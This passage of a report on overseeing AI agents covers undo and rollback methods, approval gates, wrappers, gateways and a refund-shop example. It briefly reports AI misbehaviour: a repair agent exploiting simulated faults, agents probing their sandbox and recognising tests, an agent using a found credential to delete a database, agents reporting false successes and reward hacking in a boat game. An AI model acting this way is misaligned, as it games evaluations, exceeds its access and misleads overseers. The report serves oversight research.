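For a state *s*, |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each number counts towards the severity score. If the score after a repair is no higher than it was before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo program reverses them from last to first. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 12 to 18 during the repair and then falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, it rises from 15 to 30, so the system returns to the state that scored 15.

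The system refuses any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also has the agent simulate commands first where possible, and lets only one agent make changes at a time.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo its actions and retry, 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from a clean state. The sample is small and the model is old. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight cases it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when a component restarted.

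Chen and colleagues prove that the severity other agents can observe never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve for application data and interactions with outside systems. Most of the refund agent's actions involve one or the other.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to long software tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier point, and the system restores the context and files together and adds a note about what went wrong. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on 82 tasks.

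| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind files but not context | 65.9% |
| Rewind both, without a note | 51.2% |
| Rewind context but not files | 43.9% |

Rewinding the context without the files was worse than never rewinding. The agent had no record of its recent changes, which were still in the workspace. The shop takes a similar risk if it restarts a crashed agent from a saved conversation. The agent may have no record of paying a refund and pay it again. The case-number check in the refund contract would block the duplicate.

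AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace, including network requests and calls to outside services. It would therefore be better suited to an agent that edits the shop's website than to one that pays its customers.

### When a restore erases good work

Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state can erase work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit to simulate a colleague's work, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time. A more cautious method, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, left both edits in place for a person to sort out. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs, but left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line.

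A similar test with a database shows why such losses are easy to miss. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check against the old copy would have reported a successful recovery.

The shop's stock figure has the same problem. Suppose the shop had 30 kettles, the agent's mistaken refunds added 5 to the figure, and customers then bought 4. The system shows 31, but the shop has 26. Restoring yesterday's figure gives 30, which is 4 too many because it ignores the kettles sold since. Subtracting the agent's 5 from the current figure gives 26. When other people keep changing a number, compensating for the agent's error can be more accurate than restoring the old value.

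An undo that a manual recommends can also be incomplete. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the usual way to reverse a commit in Git, the version-control system most programmers use, worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge was in progress it restored the files and lost the record of the merge. The shop should therefore test each undo on the records it is meant to recover. Waghmare and Sufi used only a few made-up files and databases, chosen to test particular weaknesses, so their results don't show how often a restore goes wrong.

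### Checking for an undo before acting

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive, among other hints. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers and could compare their labels with these hints for 481 of them. The labels differed from the hints for 118 tools, about a quarter. If approval started at R2, following the hints would have let 20 tools run without approval where the registry required it, and would have required approval for 41 others where the registry did not. The hints also can't be used to record that an action has a compensation, how long it can be undone or who may undo it.

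It isn't clear which set of labels is better. Waghmare and Sufi drafted theirs with AI help, and their human review was weak. Sufi, the only reviewer, approved an AI's proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Since one of the registry's creators agreed with it only about half the time, other companies will probably disagree with it too. The shop has few tools, so it can classify them itself and write down how it would undo what each one does.

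Knowing which actions are reversible did not spare people approval requests in a study by Waghmare and Sufi. They replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. But their system stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while the simpler rule stopped 18. Their system stopped the other 11 by treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, since an agent can give away data in the address it requests.

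*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks an agent's actions when it can't find a good way to undo them. Before each call that changes something, the program searches a hand-written list of tools for a sequence that would reverse the change. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8.

The test covered six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It rose for four of the six models on airline tasks but fell for five of the six on retail tasks, where the open model gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure only completed work, so the gate may have prevented some harm that they don't reflect.

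Such a gate can go wrong, as in the refund shop. If the shop fails to recover 40% of the money it tries to get back, a payment would score at most 0.6, and the gate would block all 500 refunds, including the 430 correct ones. Refunds are hard to reverse, but paying them is the agent's job. Reversibility is a better guide to how carefully the shop should check an action than to whether the agent may take it.

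In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that no planner or model can remove the consequences of an irreversible action once an agent has taken it. This follows almost directly from their definition of "irreversible", and a better model might avoid the action. Their advice to change the tools is more useful. They recommend adding ways to compensate for actions, making actions reversible by default and leaving irreversible steps until last.

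### What each method costs

Delayed deletion keeps deleted data recoverable for a set period, such as Railway's 48-hour window. A staged change is prepared and shown but takes effect only when a person or system confirms it. A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment.

| Method | Main cost | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Storage, and private data that stays longer than it should | Mistakes found after the period ends, and data that the agent overwrites instead of deleting |
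| Staged changes | Waiting, and the time of whoever confirms | Mistakes that the check misses, and facts that change before the action takes effect |
| Snapshots | Storage, and later work that a restore may erase | Anything since the last copy, and anything outside the copied system |
| Compensation | Fees, staff time and money that never comes back | Disclosures, and people who refuse to cooperate |

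Only staging can prevent a disclosure, because the other methods start after the information has been shared. The shop could hold any email with an attachment until an employee has looked at it.

Snapshots are useful when a database breaks but are a poor way to correct a few bad refunds. If the shop makes 50 refunds an hour and copies its database hourly, restoring the latest copy could erase the records of up to 50 refunds that have already been paid. The agent might then pay those customers again, so the shop would have to rebuild the missing entries from the payment service's records before restarting the agent.

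The 24-hour hold is a weak kind of staged change, because the refund goes out if nobody objects. The shop could improve it by having a separate program release each refund when the warehouse scan arrives. If this program ran hourly, the 430 customers who had returned their goods would wait at most an hour after the scan instead of a day. The 70 mistaken refunds would stay on hold until a person looked at them. The agent's credential must not be able to release refunds, or a faulty agent could skip the check.

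Holding the refunds would have cost much less than recovering the money afterwards. It would not help a customer whose parcel the warehouse had lost, so somebody would still have to review the oldest held refunds each day.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' actions can be undone in everyday use. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 203 of the 536 tools do something other than read, and 115 of those are labelled irreversible. These are counts of available tools, and an agent may use some constantly and others never. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 tools, explains that tools define what an agent can do, while its autonomy depends on how people configure it.

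In the harmless replayed runs, the 1,904 approval requests amounted to about 22% of the agent's 8,761 calls. But the requests covered compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, and the runs came from benchmarks with invented customers.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examines a different question, how independently agents work in real deployments. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than 5. In 16 of its 20 case studies, agents followed workflows that people had laid out in advance. These constraints limit how many mistakes an agent can make before someone checks its work, but they don't limit the damage from a single mistake, since the PocketOS agent deleted the database with one request.

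Evidence on recovery is just as thin. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and called rollback the rarest capability. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability practices including rollback, found only one study of agent applications in production.

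A company could collect the missing figures from its own logs. A shop, for example, could label each tool with a class, count the agent's calls in each class, and record how much it recovered whenever it tried to reverse one. If it tried to reverse 70 paid refunds and 42 customers repaid, its recovery rate for paid refunds would be 60%. It could use that rate to decide how long it is worth holding a refund before paying it.

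## What can an organisation do where the structure is missing?

Holding each refund until the warehouse scanned the returned goods would have prevented the 70 mistaken payments, but this works only if a program can read the scans, and an older warehouse system might have no API. Other gaps are less technical. Only an experienced employee may know the rule for refunding a broken item, a whole department may share one password, and two departments may exchange information through a spreadsheet whose columns keep changing.

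### How common are the gaps?

Good figures are scarce, and some come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran cite a survey of 505 data leaders run by Drexel University and Precisely, a company that sells data software. In it, 87% considered their data ready for AI, while 43% called data readiness their main obstacle to benefiting from AI. At least 30% must have given both answers, so such impressions are a poor guide to the state of the systems.

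*Measuring Agents in Production* is more independent, because its researchers had no ties to the 20 teams they interviewed in 2025. In five of the 20 cases, the team had difficulty connecting to old systems and meeting their security and compliance requirements, which limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. The true share is probably higher than a quarter, by an unknown amount, because all 20 teams had an agent in production or a final pilot, and the sample leaves out organisations whose systems stopped the project. The study also didn't count shared passwords or unwritten rules.

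A shop can learn more about its gaps in an afternoon by following ten refunds from complaint to payment and writing down each point where an employee opened a spreadsheet, typed a shared password or asked a colleague what to do.

### Withholding, reading and copying

The simplest option is to withhold the task. Anthropic did this in Project Vend, an experiment in which a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. The agent could research suppliers but had no means of paying them, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. An overseer can then be certain that the agent won't cause one kind of harm, unless it finds a credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. Staff still have to do the withheld work, and an agent that can't pay refunds can still tell a customer that the money is on its way.

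Read-only access lets the agent look things up and recommend an action, and the overseer can compare that recommendation with what staff decide. It was the most common precaution in *Measuring Agents in Production*, where six teams used it. One team's agent investigates faults in running software and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. The main weakness is that reading can cause harm too. In the study's survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

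Three of the teams had their agents work on a copy of the system. One agent converts old code in a mirrored environment, and its changes reach the real code only after automated checks pass. The overseer can see exactly what would change before the changes take effect. The method suits code because tests can show whether the code still works. With a copy of the shop's order database, an overseer could see which refunds an agent would have paid, but not how a customer would have answered the agent's questions.

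A copy also needs to be properly isolated. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which put agents in simulated worlds, describes early runs that weren't. Agents read the source code of their world and came across other runs. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then gave each agent its own view of the file system and no network access beyond the simulated world. An agent that recognises a copy may behave differently on the live system, in which case the overseer could learn less from good results on the copy.

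### Putting a wrapper around an old system

A wrapper is a small program that offers the agent a few defined operations and translates them into whatever the old system accepts. According to *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026), a thin wrapper is enough if the old software already validates its inputs, returns structured results and reports errors that the caller can act on. Otherwise the wrapper has to do these things itself.

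If the old system can be used only through its screens, the wrapper may have to operate them. *Agentic Nesting* (2026) notes that scripts that do this break when the screens change, and proposes using an agent that understands the application instead. Such an agent might cope with a button that has moved, but the overseer would depend on a model's reading of the screen.

A common mistake is to turn every function of the old system into a separate tool. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise offering five to ten operations that match business tasks, because models choose badly among 50 similar ones. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) give similar advice from the bank Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. When a task always needs both the courier's tracking data and the bank's order record, they write one tool that fetches both and returns only the fields the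 model needs. The model then can't fetch them in the wrong order or lose a result.

Wrappers that change several systems can fail halfway. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a customer's record but fails to add a comment to the support ticket. The wrapper should report which steps succeeded. Nubank also makes its actions idempotent, so repeating a call has no further effect, because a model may retry when a result is unclear. The case number in the shop's refund contract likewise prevents a repeated call from issuing a second refund.

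*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested a layer of this kind on an existing business application. The layer shows the model only the actions the current user may take, checks each request before it reaches the application, and asks the user to choose when a name matches several records. In 25 trials, the agent completed 23 tasks with the layer and caused no unsafe changes. It completed 17 when the researchers switched off the safety features. Specific error messages helped the model correct its requests. Without them, it retried blindly or reported successes that hadn't happened.

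The application's own checks stopped all but two of the violations even without the layer. Both were changes to the wrong record, and they passed because the user had permission to make them and the requests were well formed. The shop would have this problem if two customers were called Maria Silva and an employee asked the agent to refund "Maria's order".

Sohail and Haider were testing their own design, and they ran only 25 trials. Their application also had good checks of its own, so the trials don't show how well the layer would do on an older system with few checks, where it would have much more to catch.

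### Gateways and rebuilding

A gateway is a program that carries every call between the agents and the organisation's systems, so the overseer has one place to set limits and one log to read. The gateway in *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) checks each call's format, the user's permissions, whether the record belongs to the right business or location, and how risky the call is. It holds riskier calls for a person to review. It can also preview a call's effects without carrying it out, which is called a dry run.

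A gateway can partly make up for a shared password. Suppose the shop's old payment program allows only one account. If the gateway signs in to that account for the agent, the gateway's log separates the agent's refunds from those of the staff, which the payment program can't do. The shop must first change the password and keep the new one away from the agent. *Beyond Autonomy*'s claim that bypassing its gateway is "architecturally impossible" holds only if the agent has no other way in. A gateway outage also stops every agent that depends on it.

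The most expensive option is to rebuild the interface, which can give the overseer documented operations, individual accounts and a proper log, but the old system may depend on something nobody remembers. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe such a problem in an old weather-radar workflow, a chain of computing jobs that they modernised with an agent's help. The workflow had three layered faults, including a leftover file that silently overrode the current settings. After they fixed all three, all 86 jobs ran. This suggests that agents can help with rebuilding, but Thareja and colleagues chose the case themselves and didn't measure how much effort the agent saved.

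### Drafting a contract from what already exists

Wrappers and gateways can enforce only rules that somebody has written down. An organisation can recover many of its rules from code, documents, logs and staff.

PegasusAI Studio, built by Thareja and colleagues, does this with code. It reads a program's source without running it and derives a form for the user and a schema for the agent. When a workflow for analysing gravitational waves was first launched from its form, the form sent a comma-separated list, but the program expected separate values. An agent changed the program to accept both, and all 350 jobs then ran. The schema had looked plausible until that launch, so a contract recovered this way needs testing with real calls.

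Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend extracting the rules from documents in advance, having a person check them, and storing each one with a link to its source passage. When the passage changes, a person reviews the rule, because software can detect the change but not whether it affects the rule. If no stored rule covers a case, they want the agent to refer it to a person instead of interpreting the policy itself.

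A model can write a first draft of the missing structure, as one did for the Soteria system's rules. The organisation should give the model the purpose of each operation but not the code, as in the study by Weng and colleagues.

Logs are the most tempting source and the most misleading, because they record what people did, which may not be what anyone intended. Suppose 9,700 of the shop's last 10,000 refunds followed a warehouse scan and 300 did not. A model might propose that every refund needs a scan. The manager asks the staff about the 300 and learns that 240 were for broken glass that wasn't worth sending back and 60 were mistakes. A contract that always required a scan would block refunds like the 240, while the 60 mistakes could be repeated under a contract that allowed every past pattern.

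Logs also contain few examples of what a rule forbids, since staff may not record the requests they turn down. If no past refund exceeds $900, there may be a limit, or perhaps nobody has asked for more. Interviews can settle such questions, but people often forget the exceptions they make. Showing an employee an odd refund from the log and asking why they paid it will probably reveal more than asking them to recite the policy.

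An existing agent's good behaviour is no safer as a source. When Nubank moved one of its agents from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before answering. GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should do this without being told. The team fixed the problem by adding one instruction.

### A warehouse that reports once a night

Suppose the shop is about to introduce its refund agent, and staff currently pay every refund. The warehouse's system has no API. At 2 am it exports a spreadsheet of the parcels that workers scanned before midnight, so a parcel scanned at 9 am on Monday shows up 17 hours later.

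Old data is more dangerous when the facts it records can change. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe a pricing agent that quotes yesterday's $49.99 after the price has risen to $59.99, which costs the company $10 per sale. An old spreadsheet of returned parcels delays refunds but rarely causes wrong ones, because a parcel recorded as arrived has still arrived unless the warehouse later corrects the scan.

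The shop could widen the agent's authority in three steps.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Test it must pass first |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Read orders and the latest spreadsheet, and draft decisions | Its credential can't pay or change anything |
| With a wrapper | Pay up to $200 for items that the spreadsheet lists as received | At most two wrong payments in 3,500 drafts, none in planted cases, and 300 spreadsheet rows that match the shelves |
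| With a live feed | Pay the same refunds on the day the parcel arrives | Two weeks in which staff can explain every difference between the feed and the spreadsheet |

In the first week, the agent drafts a decision on every request. Staff decide as usual without seeing the drafts, so they can't approve them out of habit. A program compares the two decisions on each request, and the manager reviews only the disagreements. The method misses cases where the agent and the staff make the same mistake.

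The pass mark depends on what the shop can tolerate. If it accepts one wrong payment a day, or about $80, the agent may be wrong in one of 500 cases, which is 0.2%. An agent with exactly that error rate would get through 1,500 drafts without a mistake only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.002)<sup>1,500</sup> ≈ 0.05

Three days of perfect drafts would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower. Over a full week of 3,500 drafts, the shop can allow at most two wrong payments.

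This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often aren't. All 70 mistaken refunds came from misreading one status, and the shop could not have found that mistake by checking a week in which the status never appeared. The shop should therefore plant difficult cases, such as a printed label with no parcel, a repeated request, and an order where the customer returned only one of two lamps.

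The wrapper loads the spreadsheet each night and reports only whether the warehouse has received a given item from a given order. The refund server checks the same table before it pays. Rows with a missing order number, or with more items than the customer bought, go to a person. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend measuring freshness from the last successful load rather than the last change in the data, because otherwise a failed export would look like a day with no changes. If the file doesn't arrive, the agent should go back to drafting.

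The agent will now act on the spreadsheet, so the shop also needs to know whether the spreadsheet is accurate. If workers compare 300 rows with the goods on the shelves and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. The shop can then follow Nubank, which at first gives a new version of an agent 1–5% of traffic. At 5%, the agent would pay 25 refunds a day, totalling about $2,000.

Once the agent handles all the refunds, the nightly file makes about 500 of them payable at the same moment, and the $8,000 hourly cap stops the agent after the first 100. The manager would get a false alarm every morning and might learn to ignore the alarm. Spreading the payments over the ten-hour day would keep them at about $4,000 an hour.

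A live feed would report each scan within a minute, but it would remove an unwritten safeguard. The warehouse supervisor has had until midnight to correct wrong scans. If there are five a day, an agent that pays refunds immediately could lose about $400 a day. Running the feed alongside the spreadsheet for two weeks would reveal the problem, because the wrong scans would appear in the feed but not in the spreadsheet. The shop could then hold each refund until the supervisor has closed the shift. It should also switch the feed off once to confirm that refunds stop.

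Sadalage and Chandrasekaran would be stricter, since they want a person to approve every irreversible action at every stage. They consider a $200 payment to an outside account riskier than a $50,000 internal correction that the company can reverse. Their rule could mean 500 approvals a day for this shop. The hold is a reasonable compromise because the shop can cancel a refund until the money leaves.

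### Does it help to build the structure first?

Gupta and colleagues at Nubank call it a common failure to start with prompts and add infrastructure later. They recommend first building secure access to customer data, actions that are safe to repeat, and a log of every tool call, because these remain useful when the model changes.

Nubank has unusually good evidence that its agents improved. In tests with live customers, it compared ten versions of an agent for undelivered bank cards with its earlier support system. The first version could only search help articles and pass customers to staff. Later ones could track a card and send a replacement. The share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by 29 percentage points. A satisfaction score rose by 37 points, to within 10 points of the score for expert staff. Satisfaction also rose with four other agents, although the one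 for overdue debts still scored 23.6 points below expert staff.

These A/B tests compared whole versions, which differed in their instructions and tools and sometimes in their model. They show that the later versions were better, but no test compared building the data and action layers first with the reverse order, so the advice on ordering rests on the team's experience. Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of control, since an agent that refunded everyone would probably score very well.

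PegasusAI Studio follows the rule "Autonomy must follow evidence". Its agents run scientific workflows on shared computers under the identity of the scientist using them. They can edit the scientist's project files freely but must ask before writing anywhere else, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. They always need approval to submit a workflow. After a failed run, Studio records whether the user asked the agent for help and whether the next run worked, then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues plan to use the answers to decide which actions no longer need approval.

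When the paper was written, no answers had been collected and no kind of action had moved to full autonomy. Most users so far had been Studio's developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software. The account has no control group, so it supports treating the rule as sensible but does not prove that it works.

Project Vend is closer to the refund shop. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, the agent made too many mistakes to run the business successfully. For the second phase, the company added a customer database, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and better web research. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the required procedures were among the most effective changes.

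The added procedures and tools may well have helped, but there was no control group, and Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the agent's instructions. Its employees also grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts. The choice of model alone can matter a lot. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run the same simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Grok 4.6, in fifth place, with $9,047.

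One addition, a manager for the agent, probably didn't help. Anthropic gave the role to a second agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Most of the changes Anthropic describes gave the agent better information or instructions, which it could still ignore. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have blocked the PlayStation giveaway, whatever the reporters said to the agent.

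## Could better models or human judgement do without this structure?

Recovering old rules, wrapping old systems and reconciling records all take work, so a shop might prefer to wait for a model that doesn't need this work done. It might also point out that its staff have handled refunds for years without a written contract. Some critics go further and argue that legible structure is itself harmful.

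### Models that read messy systems

A capable model can infer much of what a schema or contract would specify. It could learn from five years of support emails that staff refund broken glass without asking for it back, and do the same without anyone writing the rule down. If models keep improving, a company that spends two years documenting its systems may find that its agents no longer need the documents.

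In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how well agents notice unstated requirements. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to spare active projects and files without a backup. The agents could discover such requirements by exploring a simulated world. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. That rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one solved. But some model had therefore already solved each scenario by early 2026, so newer models will probably score much higher.

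Exploring helps only if the fact the agent needs is somewhere it can look. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with David Liu, a colleague. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the HR department may read. HR had put it there temporarily, and neither the file's name nor the tools' output reveals the restriction. Each of five models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases.

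Wu and Gong then built a checking program with access to the missing facts. Before each action, it copies a map of the company's people, documents and projects, applies the action to the copy and tests seven conditions, such as whether a restricted document would reach the wrong reader. It classified 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that saw only the content. This comparison favours the checker because the researchers built both the map and the test cases, and a real company's map would have gaps. The models could also have asked the user before sharing anything. But a more intelligent model would have had no more information about who was allowed to read the file.

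One answer is to connect the agent to HR's records. That works if HR has recorded who may read each file, which is the kind of structure the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, describing a test in which an agent must apply 11 purchasing rules scattered through realistic policy documents, with irrelevant documents mixed in. A model that reads well may not need a tidy list of rules, but somebody still has to write the rules down.

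A model that knows about a danger won't necessarily avoid it, either. Current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the ROGUE-AI sessions that contained a hazard, sometimes after reading output that revealed the hazard.

### Would a better agent help its overseer?

Suppose a future model works out all the shop's rules and issues 500 correct refunds a day. The manager, who has no list of those rules, still can't tell whether the refunds are correct. An optimist could reply that a reliable enough agent, like a pocket calculator, wouldn't need an overseer.

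People trust calculators because they can compare the results with known answers. The shop would have to check refunds the same way. By the same calculation as for the trial drafts, it needs about 3 / *p* correct refunds in a row, where *p* is the highest error rate it will accept. Three days were enough to verify a rate of one mistake in 500, but one in 10,000 would take 30,000 refunds, or 60 days. A better agent takes longer to verify, and the shop may have to start again when the supplier changes the model. Throughout those 60 days, somebody needs records that show the right answer for each refund.

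In a stronger version of the argument, the overseer also uses a capable model. This second model could read the free-text refund log, the courier's web pages and the customers' emails, and give the manager a list of suspicious refunds each evening. This could avoid much of the work of tidying the records in advance. The second model would probably have found the 70 refunds for goods that never came back, provided it didn't also mistake a printed label for a returned parcel.

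Neither a better model nor a human reviewer can recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as a manager's approval of a $250 refund. In the ServiceNow tests by Gupta and colleagues, models were much better at detecting rule violations when given a log of the database changes than when given only the tools' replies.

Better models weaken the case for tidy formats more than the case for complete records. A shop could leave `reason` as free text and have a model sort the answers later, but the model could not fill in a missing amount or approval, or tell who used a key that everyone shares.

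### Trust, custom and liability

Organisations have never specified everything they expect of their staff. A shop explains a new clerk's job in a morning and relies on the clerk's sense of what is reasonable. If incomplete instructions are good enough for people who handle money, it seems odd to require fuller ones for an AI agent.

Economists and lawyers have studied why such arrangements work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to AI. A contract here is an agreement between people, rather than the conditions on a piece of software. Its writers can't foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones may cost more than it saves. Some conditions are useless in a contract because no court could verify them. Sometimes both sides deliberately leave a question open until they know more. Even a simple promise to deliver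 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that is rewarded for each box it carries across a room with a person who is paid for doing the same. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. The person walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the person knows that law and custom add implied terms. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty.

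That paper was about programs that pursue a numerical reward. A current language model has been trained on a lot of text about vases and would probably go around one too. It is less clear what consequences the model would face if it didn't.

| What restrains a clerk | What remains of it with an agent |
|---|---|
| Custom | Much of the general kind, which models learn from text, but not the shop's own unwritten habits |
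| Fear of losing the job or a good name | Little for the agent, though its supplier can lose a customer |
| Guilt | Nothing that an overseer can rely on |
| Liability | A claim against the shop or the supplier, after the harm and only with evidence |
| Trust from long acquaintance | A track record, which may not apply to the next model |

Liability carries over best, because a company can be held liable whatever kind of worker it uses. It gives the shop a reason to supervise its agent and the supplier a reason to build a safer one. But a claim needs evidence of who did what. A shop whose staff and agent share one key would struggle to show that the agent, not an employee, had paid a stranger $4,000.

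The larger difficulty is that an agent handles more cases than a clerk does, and faster. Suppose ten clerks handle 50 refunds each, and 70 of the day's customers have printed a return label but sent nothing back. A clerk who believes that a label proves a return will get about seven of these cases wrong and lose the shop about $560 that day. A colleague may well notice and explain the mistake. If one agent handles all the refunds and makes the same mistake, it gets all 70 wrong and the shop loses $5,600. Ten copies of the agent would all make that mistake, so none would correct the others.

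The argument from human organisations defeats one version of the thesis, that oversight requires a complete specification. If it did, nobody could oversee anything, including a shop full of clerks. Even the best refund contract will leave gaps, as studies of real agent software have found, so an organisation needs somebody with the authority to decide the cases that the rules don't cover.

That authority can have little effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the capacity to carry it out in practice. The shop's manager has formal authority over every refund, but if there is no readable record of what the agent is doing, the agent has most of the real authority.

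### What formal rules leave out

James Scott objects that making something legible can damage it. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he illustrates this with forestry in 18th-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much revenue a forest would produce each year, so they measured sample plots, sorted the trees into five sizes and calculated how much timber the forest held. Their tables left out the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and thatch that local people took from the same forest, along with nearly all its plants and animals.

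Foresters then did the damage by replanting the land to suit the tables, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. For almost a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost, and other countries copied them. Then the soil that the old forest had built up ran out. The uniform trees were also more vulnerable to disease and storms, and yields fell steeply.

Such schemes discard what Scott calls *metis*, the practical knowledge people gain by doing a job in a particular place. An employee at the refund shop, for example, may know that one courier's drivers leave parcels in the rain, or that a customer who orders 40 lamps a year for a care home is worth an exception. Neither fact fits a fixed list of refund reasons. If the shop replaces its staff with an agent that has only the list, it may lose this knowledge without noticing, and its figures may look excellent for years.

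People and programs also adjust to whatever their overseers measure. France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, a quick way to estimate a building's size. According to Scott, peasants responded by building homes with as few openings as possible, which harmed rural health for more than a century. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

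The shop could easily make this mistake with its reconciliation. Suppose the manager starts judging the agent by the share of refunds that match a warehouse scan, and keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the share reaches 100%. About 2.4% of the shop's past refunds were for broken glass that wasn't worth returning, which is 12 customers a day. The agent would have to refuse these customers a refund or ask them to post the broken glass, so the service would get worse even though the measure improved.

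Economists have found that it can be better to reward a measurable task less strongly when other important tasks can't be measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving to raise test scores. For the shop, this means using mismatches to identify refunds to look into, not to score the agent.

Scott doesn't claim, however, that legibility alone causes disasters. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post on his book, quotes him as saying that legibility provides the capacity for large-scale social engineering, while the desire comes from an ideology, the determination from an authoritarian state, and the opportunity from a society too weak to resist. A shop that records its refunds accurately meets only the first of these four conditions.

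Other writers replied to Scott in the same magazine. According to Cato Unbound's summary of their essays, Donald Boudreaux argued that widely readable information lets people collaborate over long distances, and Brad DeLong argued that a state can't protect people it can't see. DeLong also accepted that a visible society is more exposed to the state's cruelty and clumsiness. The customers waiting for refunds that the agent forgot are like DeLong's unseen people, since the shop can help them only if it knows about them.

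Scott's villagers knew their forest well, even though officials couldn't read that knowledge in a table. An agent new to the shop lacks the employees' knowledge, and leaving the records messy won't provide it. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep experienced staff on unusual cases and to leave a free-text note beside the list of reasons, but a much weaker reason to let an agent work without readable records.

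### A million lines of code and little human review

Legible systems can also lead people to oversee less. The clearest example is an OpenAI team that arranged its code so that its coding agent, Codex, could read it. According to Lopopolo, the team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and wrote no code by hand. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

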